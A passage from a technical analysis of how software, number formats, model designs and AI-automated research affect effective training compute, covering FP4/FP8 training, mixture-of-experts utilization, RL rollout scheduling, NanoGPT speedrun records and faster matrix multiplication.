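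Successful porting would raise both utilization and the number of usable chips, N in the formula for effective compute. If a fifth of a laboratory's total capacity is in chips it cannot use for training, porting its software to them would give a one-time 25% increase in training capacity. Afterward, the laboratory could also buy from whichever supplier had chips available, which might help it grow faster than competitors that depend on Nvidia. The worldwide effect would be smaller, because most of those chips are already in use.

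### What would make the gain grow

The gain from faster tuning would increase if new chips arrived more often, or if old software ran worse on them. The table varies both assumptions and keeps the ceiling at 75% and the time constants at 1 and 0.1 years.

| Length of generation | Starting utilization | Average, people only | Average, with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 35% | 58% | 73% | 1.27× |
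| 1 year | 35% | 50% | 71% | 1.43× |
| 6 months | 35% | 44% | 67% | 1.54× |
| 2 years | 20% | 51% | 72% | 1.41× |
| 2 years | 0% | 43% | 71% | 1.67× |

Neither shorter chip generations nor lower starting utilization could make the gain grow forever. Shortening the generations below six months hardly helps, because even AI would then spend much of each generation bringing utilization back up. If no old code ran on a new chip, so that utilization started at zero, the gain over two years would still be only 1.67×.

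Accelerator generations have become shorter. About 29 months passed between the first shipments of the A100 and the H100, 26 between the H100 and the B200, and 20 between the B200 and Rubin. But Rubin can run kernels written for the B200, so engineers can start with good software and tune it later. Full rewrites have therefore become less frequent recently.

Starting gaps also show no steady trend. Generic code reached about the same share of peak on the B200 as FlashAttention-2 did on the H100, or slightly less. The gap should be smaller on Rubin because kernels can be reused. According to Ibarra and colleagues, it will probably widen again with Feynman, the next generation, whose new design will require rewriting many kernels.

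Compatible kernels still leave some of Rubin's features unused. Its tensor cores can discard half of the attention scores and work only on the rest, at twice the speed. Early tests by the cloud company CoreWeave apparently did not use this feature, and Nvidia has not published how it affects accuracy. With so many chips arriving at once, even small losses of efficiency are expensive. Nvidia's Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in their first quarter (Shilov, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026).

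Automation would produce a lasting growth gain if chips became so hard to program that people reached lower utilization with each generation while AI did not. The gap between human and AI utilization would then keep widening, with no fixed limit. At first sight, the decline in human utilization has already begun. Utilization fell from 41% in Meta's Llama 3 run on H100s to 21% in Reflection AI's Beam run on GB300s roughly two years later. If the hardware caused the whole decline and AI could prevent it every time, automation would make effective compute grow by an extra factor of 1.4 a year.

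But Beam is a mixture of experts and Llama 3 is not, so much of the decline probably comes from the difference between the models. Nvidia's benchmarks of Qwen3-235B are a fairer comparison because they use the same model on both generations. It reached 32% on H100s and about 30% on GB200s, which contain Blackwell chips similar to the B200. Preventing a loss of that size in every two-year generation would add only about 4% a year. For attention kernels, the best public result rose from 75% of peak on the H100 to 79% on the B200.

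### AI-assisted chip design

Automation could also raise the peak throughput of the chips themselves. Suppose AI made each new generation 10% faster than it would otherwise have been. These gains would compound to 1.21× after two generations and 1.61× after five. With a new generation every two years, this would add about 5% a year to the growth of effective compute for as long as designers could sustain the gains.

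The published evidence is much weaker for chip design than for kernels. Google DeepMind uses AlphaEvolve to help design TPUs, but it has not published how much faster this made a finished chip.

Engineers usually discover a chip's bottlenecks by trying to write fast code for it, as they did with exponentials on the B200. If AI can write good kernels for a simulated chip, designers could find these bottlenecks before production and change the hardware. Tuned kernels could also be ready when the chip ships, which would remove most of the ramp in efficiency after launch. One existing simulator, *GPU-Tile-Sim*, moved from the H100's generation to the B200 after changes to about 11% of its core code, although its comparison with published B200 measurements was only a rough check.

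## How far lower-precision number formats can go

Much of the speedup in new accelerators comes from arithmetic on shorter numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training* lists the GB300's peak as 2,500 teraFLOP/s in the 16-bit BF16 format, 5,000 in an 8-bit format and 15,000 in a 4-bit one. (Published BF16 peaks for this chip vary between 2,250 and 2,500.) A laboratory can use the extra speed only if its models still train well with coarsely rounded numbers, and only a limited number of bits can be removed.

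### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, some hold the exponent, which sets the number's scale, and the rest hold its digits, called the mantissa.

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 |
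| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 |

A chip's wires and registers carry a fixed number of bits per cycle, so halving the bits per number roughly doubles peak throughput. A multiplier's area shrinks even faster, roughly with the square of the mantissa's length, and designers choose how many multipliers to include. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, FP4 is twice as fast as FP8 on the GB200 and three times as fast on the GB300.

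FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Most numbers in a model are so small that they would round to zero, so chips store them in blocks that share a scale factor. Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. Dividing the block by a scale factor of 0.005 turns that number into 6. Another number, 0.011, becomes 2.2, rounds to 2, and comes back as 0.010 when the chip multiplies by the scale factor. But if the block also contained a 3, the scale factor would have to be 0.5, and both small numbers would round to zero.

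Smaller blocks limit the damage from such outliers. In MXFP4, an industry standard, 32 numbers share a scale factor that has to be a power of two. In Nvidia's NVFP4, 16 numbers share an 8-bit floating-point factor, and the whole matrix has another factor in FP32. The 8-bit factors raise storage from 4 to 4.5 bits per number, but they seem to be worth the extra space. When Nvidia trained an 8-billion-parameter model in each format, MXFP4 needed 36% more text to reach the same loss as NVFP4.

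### Faster runs with lower utilization

Utilization depends on which format's peak throughput is the denominator. NVIDIA measured the training speed of Llama 3.1 405B on 128 GB300s in both FP8 and NVFP4.

| | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per GPU (teraFLOP/s) | 2,103 | 3,633 |
| Share of the format's own peak | 42% | 24% |
| Share of the BF16 peak | 84% | 145% |

Switching from FP8 to NVFP4 made training 1.73 times as fast, although utilization fell from 42% to 24%. In the formula for effective compute, peak throughput (P) tripled and utilization (U) fell to 0.58 of its former value. Measured against the BF16 peak, the FP8 run appears to reach 84% utilization, which is above the practical ceiling for a single large matrix multiplication, and the NVFP4 run appears to reach 145%, which is impossible.

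The fall to 24% does not mean that better kernels could win back the difference. NVIDIA used FP4 only in the feed-forward layers, which hold about 81% of this model's parameters. If the other 19% ran in BF16, even perfect code would average only

1 / (0.81/15,000 + 0.19/2,500) ≈ 7,700 teraFLOP/s

and the run reached 47% of that. Most of the apparent headroom is therefore in layers that engineers have not yet dared to convert.

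The choice between BF16 and FP8 peak as the denominator probably also explains why Together AI put DeepSeek-V3's utilization at about 20% and Baobao Algorithm Notes put it at 37%. DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours to train the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters per token (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024)). By the rule of 6, each GPU performed about 343 trillion useful operations per second, which is 35% of its BF16 peak and 17% of its FP8 peak. Utilization comparisons across years can therefore mislead unless they use the same format's peak, a problem that comparing useful operations per second avoids.

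### How DeepSeek made FP8 work

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, a variant of the H100 for the Chinese market. These chips can multiply FP8 numbers, but their hardware supports only one scale factor per matrix, so a single outlier could ruin the precision of all the other numbers in the matrix. DeepSeek's engineers added finer scaling in software, with a separate factor for each group of 128 activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) and each 128-by-128 block of parameters.

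The second problem was imprecise addition. A matrix multiplication sums thousands of products, and the H800's tensor cores kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding the products of FP8 numbers. In a test with 4,096 products per sum, the error reached nearly 2%. After every 128 products, the engineers therefore had the program move the partial sums to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which applied the scale factors and continued adding in FP32. To keep the tensor cores busy, one group of threads multiplied while another moved its own partial sums.

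Some parts of the model stayed in BF16 or FP32, including attention, normalization and the step that chooses experts for each token. The optimizer kept a high-precision copy of the parameters, because a training step often changes a parameter by less than the gap between neighboring FP8 values, and rounding would erase the change.

In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from BF16 training, which DeepSeek considers within the normal variation between runs. The company also asked chip makers for more precise sums and built-in support for block scaling. Nvidia had already announced block scaling for its Blackwell generation, whose hardware now does the scaling that DeepSeek's engineers had to program by hand.

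### Training runs in FP4

In its first long test of NVFP4, Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and a version trained in FP8 scored 62.62%. On coding, the NVFP4 model scored 56.7% and the FP8 model 59.5%, a gap Nvidia suspects is partly noise. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5% higher at the end.

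Training failed when every linear layer (a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters) used FP4. Nvidia kept 16% of these layers in BF16, mostly at the end of the model, and left attention in higher precision too. The rest of the recipe reduces rounding errors. Before calculating parameter gradients, the program mixes the numbers in each group of 16 to spread any outlier across the group. It also rounds gradients up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so 2.2 becomes 2 with 80% probability and 3 with 20%. The average remains 2.2, so small gradients are not all rounded to zero. Removing any one of these measures made the 12-billion-parameter model worse.

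Nvidia has since used NVFP4 for much larger models, both mixtures of experts. The last column of the table uses the rule of 6.

| Model | Published | Parameters (used per token) | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12B test model | September 2025 | 12 billion (all) | 10 trillion | 7 × 10^23 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | April 2026 | 120 billion (12 billion) | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |

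*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) calls its training run the largest stable and accurate one in NVFP4 that Nvidia knows of. To estimate how much rounding raised the loss, Nvidia copied the model at three points, trained each copy in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens and compared the losses, which differed by less than 0.4% on average. This comparison may understate the effect of rounding, because a copy switched late in training could carry over damage that a model trained in BF16 from the start would not have. The run became unstable at one point, but switching to BF16 did not help, so FP4 was probably not the cause.

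*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that, as a side effect of training in NVFP4, more and more gradients became exactly zero, until 7% of all parameters had a zero gradient. In a test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16, and switching back to BF16 returned the number to normal.

A small gap in loss can cancel much of a speedup. In the comparison with MXFP4, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more training text. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.3% requires about 10% more training, and closing a gap of 1.5% requires about 59% more. These are crude estimates, since the amount of extra text needed changes with the model's size and the length of training. Laboratories can shrink the gap by finishing the run in BF16.

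Measured speedups are far below the ratio of the formats' peak speeds. NVIDIA's short benchmarks ran 1.31 to 1.73 times as fast in NVFP4 as in FP8. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports a speedup of only about 20% over BF16 for a small model, whose training later switched to BF16 for roughly the last quarter of its planned 6 trillion tokens. Thinking Machines Lab, which used NVFP4 only in the forward pass of the expert layers, gained 8% in pretraining and 20% in reinforcement learning over 8-bit training.

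Amdahl's law explains part of the shortfall, but FP4 also creates new work. The chip has to read a whole matrix once to find its scale factor before it can convert any of it. Hu (2026) reports in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* that FP4 does not automatically speed up attention, because converting the softmax results becomes the bottleneck. At Thinking Machines Lab, faster computation made communication between GPUs a bottleneck, so the engineers compressed that communication as well.

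### The best precision for a fixed budget

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models at between 3 and 16 bits to find out which precision gives the best model for a given amount of compute. They found that rounding acts like a loss of parameters. A model with N parameters, trained at P bits, performs like a full-precision model with

N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

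parameters, where γ is a constant estimated from the experiments. The exponent is 3 because parameters, activations and attention each lose some precision. Kumar and colleagues assume that each operation costs an amount proportional to P. Reaching a given N_eff on a given amount of text then costs an amount proportional to P / (1 − e^(−P/γ))³. The budget does not appear in this expression, so the best precision is the same for small and large runs.

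Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits, and warn that below 4 bits a model would need more than four times as many parameters. Setting γ to 4 roughly reproduces both results:

| Bits | Effective share of parameters | Cost relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 8 | 65% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.94 |
| 2 | 6% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1% | 5.5 |

By this estimate, going from 16 bits to 8 cuts the compute needed by about a quarter, but going on to 4 loses most of that saving. The best precision stays fixed unless a laboratory has already chosen the model's size and trains it on more and more text, in which case it rises slowly.

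Later work supports the general idea behind Kumar and colleagues' law better than its specific numbers. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also treats low precision as a loss of effective capacity that levels off as bits are added. But the FP4 runs did much better than expected for a model missing three quarters of its parameters. Kumar and colleagues fitted their law to plain integer formats, without the random rounding and block scaling that Nvidia used, so better recipes have lowered the optimal precision.

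Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, that higher precision eventually becomes the better choice as budgets grow, because some rounding error remains however large the model or dataset becomes, while other sources of error shrink. In their simplest example, the best value for a parameter is 0.25, but the model can use only whole numbers, so the best available choice is 0. Training keeps nudging the unrounded value upward until it rounds to 1, then pushes it back down. As a result, the model uses 1 a quarter of the time, however long training lasts.

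Kim and colleagues estimate the amount of training compute above which an 8-bit format is a better choice than NVFP4. If NVFP4 training is 3 times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast, the threshold is about 10^20 operations for the forward pass and about 5 × 10^22 for the whole run. Frontier runs are far larger, so this would rule out FP4 for all of them. However, the largest experiment used about 2 × 10^20 operations, so the whole-run threshold is extrapolated from runs at least 250 times smaller.

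Nemotron 3 Ultra gives mixed evidence on this. Its initial gap to BF16 was 0.27% after 5 trillion tokens, 0.28% after 10 trillion and 0.25% after 16 trillion, so more text hardly reduced it, as Kim and colleagues would expect. But the gap was much smaller than the 1.07% they measured with the best FP4 recipe on a 430-million-parameter model. Part of the difference must come from the many layers Nvidia kept in higher precision. A theoretical analysis, *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026), finds that low precision need not set a lower limit on the error if models and training runs keep growing, although where rounding happens affects how quickly the error falls.

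Researchers do not yet agree on whether the forward or backward pass of training needs more bits. Kim and colleagues found that rounding does more harm in the forward pass, and advise prioritizing that pass when choosing what to keep in 8 bits. Thinking Machines Lab instead runs the forward pass in 4 bits and keeps the backward pass at higher precision. It worries more about consistent rounding errors in the backward pass, which can build up from step to step. A 4-bit forward pass also means that the finished model needs no conversion before users run it in 4 bits.

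### The steps that remain below 4 bits

Going from 4 bits to 1 takes two halvings. If each halving doubled throughput, the total gain would be a factor of 4, equal to about 10 months of growth in training compute at fivefold per year. On the same assumption, going from 32 bits to 1 would give only a factor of 32, or about 26 months of growth.

The remaining gain could exceed a factor of 4, because designers can more than double throughput at each step. Two triplings, like the GB300's from FP8 to FP4, would bring a factor of 9, worth 16 months. Memory traffic would fall by only a factor of 3, because scale factors do not shrink along with the numbers. With one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers, storage would go from 4.5 bits per number to 1.5. Training runs would also speed up by less than peak throughput. If each halving of the bit width sped up training by 20%, as the whole move from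 BF16 to FP4 did for Dory, the two halvings together would be worth less than three months.

It is also doubtful that training can use these steps. None of the large runs above goes below 4 bits, and by Kumar and colleagues' formula, 2-bit training would cost twice as much as 16-bit training for the same result. Better recipes could change this, as they did for FP4. Researchers have trained models whose parameters take only two or three values, but they usually keep the other numbers in high precision. The chip still performs high-precision multiplications, so training gets no cheaper. Inference does benefit, because the chip reads fewer bits from memory.

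Sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero, could add another step. Since the A100, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to run twice as fast when two of every four numbers in one matrix are zero. If every matrix multiplication used this, the speedup would equal another five months of growth. Number formats can't go below one bit, while a model could in principle skip ever more of its multiplications. But removing parameters reduces a model's capacity, and one of the scaling laws that Kim and colleagues compare treats sparsity and rounding as the same kind of loss. A model already rounded to 4 bits may therefore not tolerate much more loss from sparsity.

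Other number systems mostly make better use of the same bits. Logarithmic formats, for example, turn multiplication into addition, which needs a smaller circuit, but make addition harder. The UE5M3 format for scale factors uses the sign bit, which a scale factor does not need, as an extra exponent bit. Changes like these can reduce errors or save chip area, but each gives only a one-time gain.

### What automation adds

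Most of the gain from lower-precision formats has come from chip designers, who set a chip's peak speed. NVIDIA's *NVFP4 Trains with Precision of 16-Bit and Speed and Efficiency of 4-Bit* reports a 7-fold speedup in matrix multiplication from the H100's generation to Blackwell, which software alone could not have achieved on an H100.

Automated engineers can help laboratories use a new format sooner. The first chips with FP4 support shipped in late 2024. Nvidia published its 12-billion-parameter test about nine months later and Nemotron 3 Super about 16 months later. If AI had cut the 16 months to four, a laboratory would have had a temporary lead of a year. Laboratories could repeat this at most twice, because four bits can be halved only to two and then to one.

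Better recipes have a more lasting effect. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reduced the loss gap to BF16 to 0.59%, from 0.94% with Nvidia's recipe. At the exchange rate from the MXFP4 comparison, this is worth about 11% more training, or 24 days of compute growth. AI already helps with such research. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports extensive use of OpenAI's Codex to write code, run experiments and analyze the results, but gives no estimate of the time saved.

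The search for low-precision training recipes is harder to automate than kernel tuning because the important failures appear only in large models or late in training. Nvidia found that randomizing the step that spreads out outliers made no difference in small models but helped large ones. In its 12-billion-parameter model, the loss gap with higher-precision training widened only in the last fifth of the run, after 8 trillion tokens.

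## How new model designs and training methods change the ceiling

Rounding numbers to fewer bits reduces the computing resources each operation needs. Researchers can also find a model design or training method that needs fewer operations. A laboratory that switches to it may get results faster than the old method could deliver even at 100% utilization.

A public contest shows how large this effect can be. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trained a copy of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes using eight H100s. By the rule of 6, that takes 7.4 × 10^18 operations, or about 16 minutes for eight H100s at peak BF16 speed. Engineers who kept Karpathy's method could have made the run at most 2.9 times as fast. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants race to reach the same loss on the same chips. They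 got below 16 minutes in October 2024, according to the contest's log, *Modded-NanoGPT*. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports that an AI system had cut the record to 77.5 seconds by June 2026.

### Mixtures of experts

A design that needs a tenth of the operations still trains five times as fast if it halves hardware utilization. The table compares Llama 3 405B, a dense model, with DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that did better on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published. Llama 3 405B's GPU-hours are calculated from the speed Meta reported.

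| | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Share of BF16 peak | 41% | 35% |
| GPU-hours | 26 million | 2.7 million |

DeepSeek's chips did less useful arithmetic per second than Meta's, but its training run took a tenth of the GPU-hours. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so nearly all of the reduction in operations comes from using fewer parameters per token. Other improvements, such as better data, may have helped DeepSeek match Llama's quality with fewer parameters per token.

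*Piper* (2026) splits the utilization of a mixture-of-experts model into two factors: how close the chips get to peak speed while they compute, and the share of each training step they spend computing. Suppose chips reach 60% of peak while computing. If communication takes half the step, utilization is 30%, and if it takes a fifth, utilization is 48%.

Those shares are realistic. Without optimization, expert traffic can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time on H100s. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* puts the figure at about 20% on the GB200 NVL72, where fast links connect all 64 GPUs that share the experts. A design's efficiency can therefore depend heavily on the system it runs on.

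Software quality can also determine which model design is best, so an engineer who speeds up one design can change which one a laboratory chooses to train. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four models trained on 64 GPUs, and the least efficient reached only 69% of the most efficient one's utilization. A design with that handicap pays off only if it needs at least 31% fewer operations to reach the same loss. Dividing each run's operations by its utilization, to get the hardware time it really used, changed how the designs compared.

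### Sparse attention

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. In a text of 65,536 tokens, a token has about 32,768 predecessors on average, but a design with a window of 128 compares it with only the most recent 128. Kernels calculate scores in tiles, though. With tiles of 128 by 128 scores, the kernel calculates two tiles for every group of 128 tokens, or 256 scores per token, and at most half of them are useful. The kernel still does 128 times less arithmetic than full attention.

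The saving depends on a kernel that skips the unwanted tiles. Simpler software calculates every score and then discards most of them, which saves no time. In November 2024, a speedrun participant used FlexAttention, a PyTorch tool that generates kernels for such patterns. The old program used full attention over 1,024 tokens, while the new one handled sequences of about 64,000. Training time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes. Five days later, another participant cut the time to 4.66 minutes by starting with a short window and lengthening it during the run.

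### Idle chips in reinforcement learning

New training methods can also lower utilization. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to problems, a grader scores them, and the chips adjust the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In tests described in *TAILROLL* (2026), writing the answers took 50 to 76% of each training step, and the inference engines (the GPUs running copies of the model) sat idle for 17 to 57% of that writing time. If the low ends of these two ranges occur together, and so do the high ends, the idle time is 9 to 43% of the whole step. Removing it would make training 1.1 to 1.8 times as fast.

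The engines wait because answers vary greatly in length. *RollPacker* (2025) reports that the longest answers in a batch were 25 to 32 times the typical length. According to *Seer* (2025), the final phase, when only the longest answers are unfinished, can take nearly half the generation time.

According to *TAILROLL*, generation takes at least as long as the total work divided by the number of engines, and at least as long as the longest answer. Suppose 1,000 answers take an average of one minute of engine time each, and the longest takes 25 minutes. A hundred engines could share the total work in 10 minutes, but the longest answer still takes 25, so the engines are idle at least 60% of the time. With 200 engines, generation still takes at least 25 minutes, and the idle share rises to at least 80%.

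Faster arithmetic doesn't help much either, because memory speed limits text generation. *DORA* (2026) describes a further loss that idle time doesn't measure. An engine generating a single answer counts as busy, even though it could generate many at once in almost the same time.

Asynchronous systems avoid much of the waiting. *Part II* (2025) describes one in which engines start new answers as soon as they have room, while other chips train on the finished ones. As a result, some answers come from a slightly older version of the model. *Seer* notes that many practitioners still prefer to wait for every answer because this gives the most reliable training. If an asynchronous system ran 1.8 times as fast but needed 20% more steps to reach the same result, the overall speedup would be only 1.5×.

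Asynchronous systems can differ considerably in how well they handle long answers. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (2026) compares how three of them handled the same answer of about 16,000 tokens. The fastest system paused the answer whenever it outgrew its machine's available memory and resumed it on a machine with more room. This system completed the answer first, even though the answer was active for less than half of the time from start to finish.

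Other engineers keep the model up to date and shorten the wait for long answers. RollPacker groups the problems that produce them into a few separate steps, so most steps contain only short answers. Seer uses speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass.

Better scheduling recovers lost capacity, much as new kernels do when labs change chips. It will contribute to sustained growth in effective compute only if labs keep adopting workloads that people would be slow to tune.

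### The NanoGPT speedrun

Because the speedrun fixes the hardware, every improvement comes from software. Participants may change the model and the training method but not the stream of training text. AI systems set the last two records in the table, and *Aster* (2026) describes one of them.

| Date | Record | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's program |
| October 4, 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
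| October 18, 2024 | 12.0 minutes | Muon's extra work split among GPUs, newer PyTorch |
| November 19, 2024 | 5.03 minutes | FlexAttention |
| January 16, 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Several changes to attention and the optimizer |
| October 24, 2025 | 2.35 minutes | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
| By February 2026 | 95.2 seconds | Faster kernels from Aster |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes by Recursive's system |

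Algorithms account for less of the speedup in *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024) than its token counts suggest. The February 2025 version reports a record of 3 minutes and 0.73 billion tokens. Training had become 15 times as fast with 13.7 times fewer tokens, so the chips processed only about 1.1 times as many tokens per second as before. But participants had also added methods that required more computation per token, and faster code helped offset the extra work.

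The Muon optimizer learns as much as the usual optimizer from about a third fewer tokens, but it has to process each update so that no direction dominates. Doing this exactly, with a singular value decomposition, would have made Muon too slow to be useful. Muon instead uses an approximation made of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly in BF16. The approximation adds less than 2% to training time. Two weeks after Muon's first record, Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, split the extra work among the eight GPUs and cut the record from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes.

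Later, another participant wrote a kernel for one step of Muon that multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so the kernel calculates one half and copies it to the other, which halves the arithmetic.

Six of the first 41 NanoGPT speedrun records changed only systems, according to their descriptions. Together they made training 1.3 times as fast, about 9% of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale. Systems work contributed at least this much, because many other records combined it with machine learning changes. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates of the time saved by each change from July to early October 2025. Ten machine learning changes saved about 19 seconds in total, and six engineering changes saved about 9. The post counts lower precision as machine learning, and counting it as engineering would raise engineering's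 share.

Some of the engineering gains would be hard to predict. For example, the model had 64 adjustable numbers that set the strength of various connections. Changing the count to 56 or 72 saved about 1.5 seconds, or 1% of the run, and the participants still don't fully understand why. An automated search can find such gains by trial and error.

Even the contest's organizer could not fully separate systems changes from algorithmic ones. Records that change only systems need no statistical test of the loss, since they should not affect what the model learns. Four records entered without one in 2025, but a participant's tests later showed that at least two, and probably all four, ended at a loss of 3.281, just above the limit of 3.28. Jordan thinks the likely cause was an adjustment he had made to the FP8 conversion while re-timing an earlier record.

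The gains also shrink for larger models. The October 2024 version was at least 3.4 times as fast as the original on the small model. When it trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it matched GPT-2's performance on one benchmark 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's program.

### Records by AI systems

In mid-2025, AI systems struggled even to repeat these improvements. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce each record, starting from the previous one. Agents based on R1 and o3-mini fell short of the human speedups even when given a detailed explanation of the necessary code changes.

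AI systems have since also set records, though by small margins. Hiverge's system made the training program 1.3% faster in September 2025, and Locus later made it 0.9% faster. Aster cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by rewriting kernels to load data more efficiently and avoid repeated calculations. The company Recursive announced a larger gain, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment.

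These four records account for about 9% of the improvement between September 2025 and June 2026. AI's real share may be higher, since human participants can also use AI. According to BestHub's summary, Recursive's gain was 18% of the remaining distance to the hardware limit, which implies a limit of about 67 seconds. A better training method could lower that limit, as earlier ones did.

A separate track of the contest tests algorithmic work alone. Participants may change only the optimizer and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps, however long each takes. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on this track for two weeks, making about 10,000 runs that used 14,000 GPU-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

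That would be a good investment if it carried over to large models, since saving 2% of Llama 3 405B's training compute would have freed about 530,000 GPU-hours. But the agents mostly tuned and combined methods that people had published during the contest. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, the agents did not improve on the baseline.

Newer models do better on this track. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results of 153 runs with 18 models, and the best run, by Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps. In *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect writes that it is not convinced that methods from such a contest would work in real training runs.

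### Faster matrix multiplication

Since matrix multiplication takes most of the time in training, a method with fewer operations would help almost every model. The ordinary method needs n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices, so two-by-two matrices take eight. In 1969, the mathematician Volker Strassen tried to prove that eight was the minimum and instead found a method that needs only seven, as Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021) recounts.

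The entries can themselves be matrices. A program can therefore cut two large matrices into quarters, calculate seven products of quarters instead of eight, and do the same within each product. Each level removes an eighth of the remaining multiplications. For large n × n matrices, the total grows as n^2.81, because log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The extra additions this requires don't change the exponent.

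Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two four-by-four matrices with 49 multiplications instead of the usual 64. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers. This saves another 2%, but language models use real numbers. One complex multiplication takes at least three real ones, so using the scheme directly on a model's four-by-four blocks would take at least 144 real multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

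Simpler schemes already work on real hardware. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses between ordinary multiplication, Strassen's method and similar schemes for each matrix shape. The software ran 7.6 to 17.9% faster than standard libraries on several GPUs and CPUs, in most cases faster than the hardware's official peak would allow for ordinary multiplication. It also made prompt processing 11 to 18% faster in three large models, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it on training.

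The main obstacle is moving data to and from memory. For n × n matrices, one level of Strassen's original method requires 18 additions of quarter-size matrices. If a program reads and writes BF16 matrices in main memory for each addition, it moves 27n² bytes. The method saves about n³/4 operations in multiplication. If ordinary multiplication runs at 80% of peak, the method breaks even when n is about 86 times the chip's ratio of peak operations to memory bandwidth. This is about 13,000 rows on an A100 and 25,000 on an H100. The H100 threshold is above the 16,384 rows of many matrices in Llama 3 405B. Zhu and colleagues lower the threshold by doing several steps while the numbers are still in fast memory. Low precision is also a problem because sums of FP4 numbers often do not fit in FP4.

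Better kernels for the ordinary method can bring a similar gain. *CUDA-L2* (2025) used a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write multiplication kernels for the A100. Across 1,000 matrix shapes, these kernels were on average 11.4% faster than the best ones Nvidia's own automatic tuning found. They still perform every multiplication, so they cannot exceed the chip's peak throughput.

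Mathematicians long hoped to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication from 2.81 to 2, and by 2026 they had reached about 2.371. That October, OpenAI published a proof that 9/4, or 2.25, is possible, and in November a proof that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI also formalized the value in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

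The exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, but not the constant factor that multiplies it. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that packs many polynomial multiplications into fewer, so that c multiplications yield c + 2 results. With c = 10, the exponent can come close to 2.367, and with c = 100, close to 2.261. Each improvement requires far larger blocks before it reduces the number of operations, and Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its constants are enormous. If the constant were a million, the algorithm would start to need fewer operations than the ordinary method at about 40 million rows. A single BF16 matrix of that size would fill the memory of some 40,000 H100s.

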